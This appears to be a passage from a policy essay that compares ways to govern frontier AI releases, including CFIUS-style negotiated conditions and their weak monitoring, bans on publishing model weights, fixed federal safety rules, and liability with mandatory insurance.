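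CFIUS is better suited than a merger authority to dangers like hacking, because its members include the Defense Department and its job is to judge security risks. It can also examine a deal that nobody told it about, even after the deal closes. Once it clears a deal, it normally can't review it again unless the companies gave it materially false information or seriously violated their agreement. A similar exception for AI releases would clearly apply to a developer that hid bad test results.

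| | EU merger control | REMS | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company apply first? | Yes, for large deals | Yes | Only for certain deals |
| Can officials impose terms that the company did not offer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can officials reopen the terms later? | Rarely | Yes, on new safety information | Mainly after false information or a serious violation |

Conditions are uncommon. Companies filed 207 full notices in 2025, and CFIUS cleared 15 of them with conditions, according to MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, either for commercial reasons or because they and CFIUS could not agree on conditions. DLA Piper (2026) warns clients that some concerns are too fundamental, or too difficult to monitor, for any agreement to resolve.

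Monitoring is the weak point. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, but its agencies made only 40 site visits that year, about half as many as in 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. At that rate, each agreement would get a visit about once every six years. Inspectors found violations on several visits, but CFIUS does not seem to have fined anyone, as A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes. A White House memo from February 2025 also directs officials to prefer tasks that companies can finish by a set date over "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations". Antitrust officials have a similar preference. Most AI conditions would be continuing duties, so it would be hard to learn how to administer them from either CFIUS or antitrust enforcement.

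The deadlines are also less firm than they look. Refiling restarts the clock, and lapses in government funding stopped it for a total of more than 120 days in 2025. An AI developer delayed that long could lose most of its lead over competitors. CFIUS can move much faster when it negotiates, and may give companies as little as three business days to answer proposed terms, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

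The law requires CFIUS to keep confidential what companies tell it, and usually even the fact that they have filed. An AI regulator would also need to protect some details, but complete secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to notice favoritism or conditions unrelated to security.

### Banning dangerous releases

Some people would not negotiate over dangerous models at all. In 2024 the consulting firm Gladstone AI recommended a ban on publishing the weights of advanced models, with possible prison sentences for violations, according to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*. A ban is simpler to explain than a list of conditions and leaves lobbyists less to bargain over.

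The case for a ban is strongest when failure would be catastrophic. In the earlier example, conditions needed a 58% chance of working. If their failure would instead do $50 billion of harm, with everything else unchanged, they would need a 99% chance. No evidence from mergers or AI testing could support that much confidence in a new set of safeguards.

Under a ban on dangerous models, somebody still has to decide which models are dangerous. If a ban is the only option, officials under pressure from a large employer may prefer to call its model safe. A ban also gives up benefits that defenders could get from a restricted release, such as finding software flaws, as Anthropic's first partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. These objections are weaker against a ban on publishing a model's weights, because a restricted release of open weights is not possible and the developer can still sell access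 to the model.

Some developers accept that a government should be able to refuse a release. Rozenshtein quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

### The same rules for every developer

That protection is the main attraction of fixed rules. ARI (2026) complains that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI proposes holding every covered developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards. Anthropic also wants rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

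The original FRONTIER Act would have required a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a stricter system in which government agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

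Fixed rules can cover internal use and frequent updates, which release conditions handle badly. They also require fewer skilled negotiators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser, and could hardly bargain over every major release. A minimum standard may work better than a fixed waiting period, because developers in a race might respond to the wait by submitting their models before they had finished making them safe.

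The weakness of fixed rules is that somebody has to write them before seeing the model. A rule that required 300 attack tasks might be far too weak for one model and pointless for another. Legislatures and agencies also revise rules slowly. Merger law combines fixed rules with negotiation. Every large deal faces the same filing duty and legal test, and only the few that cause concern lead to negotiations. An AI law could likewise set minimum safeguards for everyone and let officials negotiate conditions for models that the standard rules did not fit. Officials should not be able to negotiate below the minimum, or developers would treat it as an opening offer.

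### Liability after harm

Supporters of liability would let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm that results. Nobody would have to predict the danger, because a court could look at what happened. Liability can also cover a model's internal use, its latest update and abilities that nobody knew about when the model was released. A developer usually knows more about its model than officials do, and the prospect of paying would give it a reason to use that knowledge.

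But victims can't always trace the harm to a model, and the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. A company worth $2 billion has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* adds that legal protections written for makers of military equipment may shield AI companies that sell to the armed forces.

A government could require developers to carry insurance, which would make more money available to victims. But an insurer that might have to pay billions would want to test the model first and could refuse to cover it without better safeguards. The developer would then still be negotiating release conditions, but with a private company that cares only about the harm it would have to pay for.
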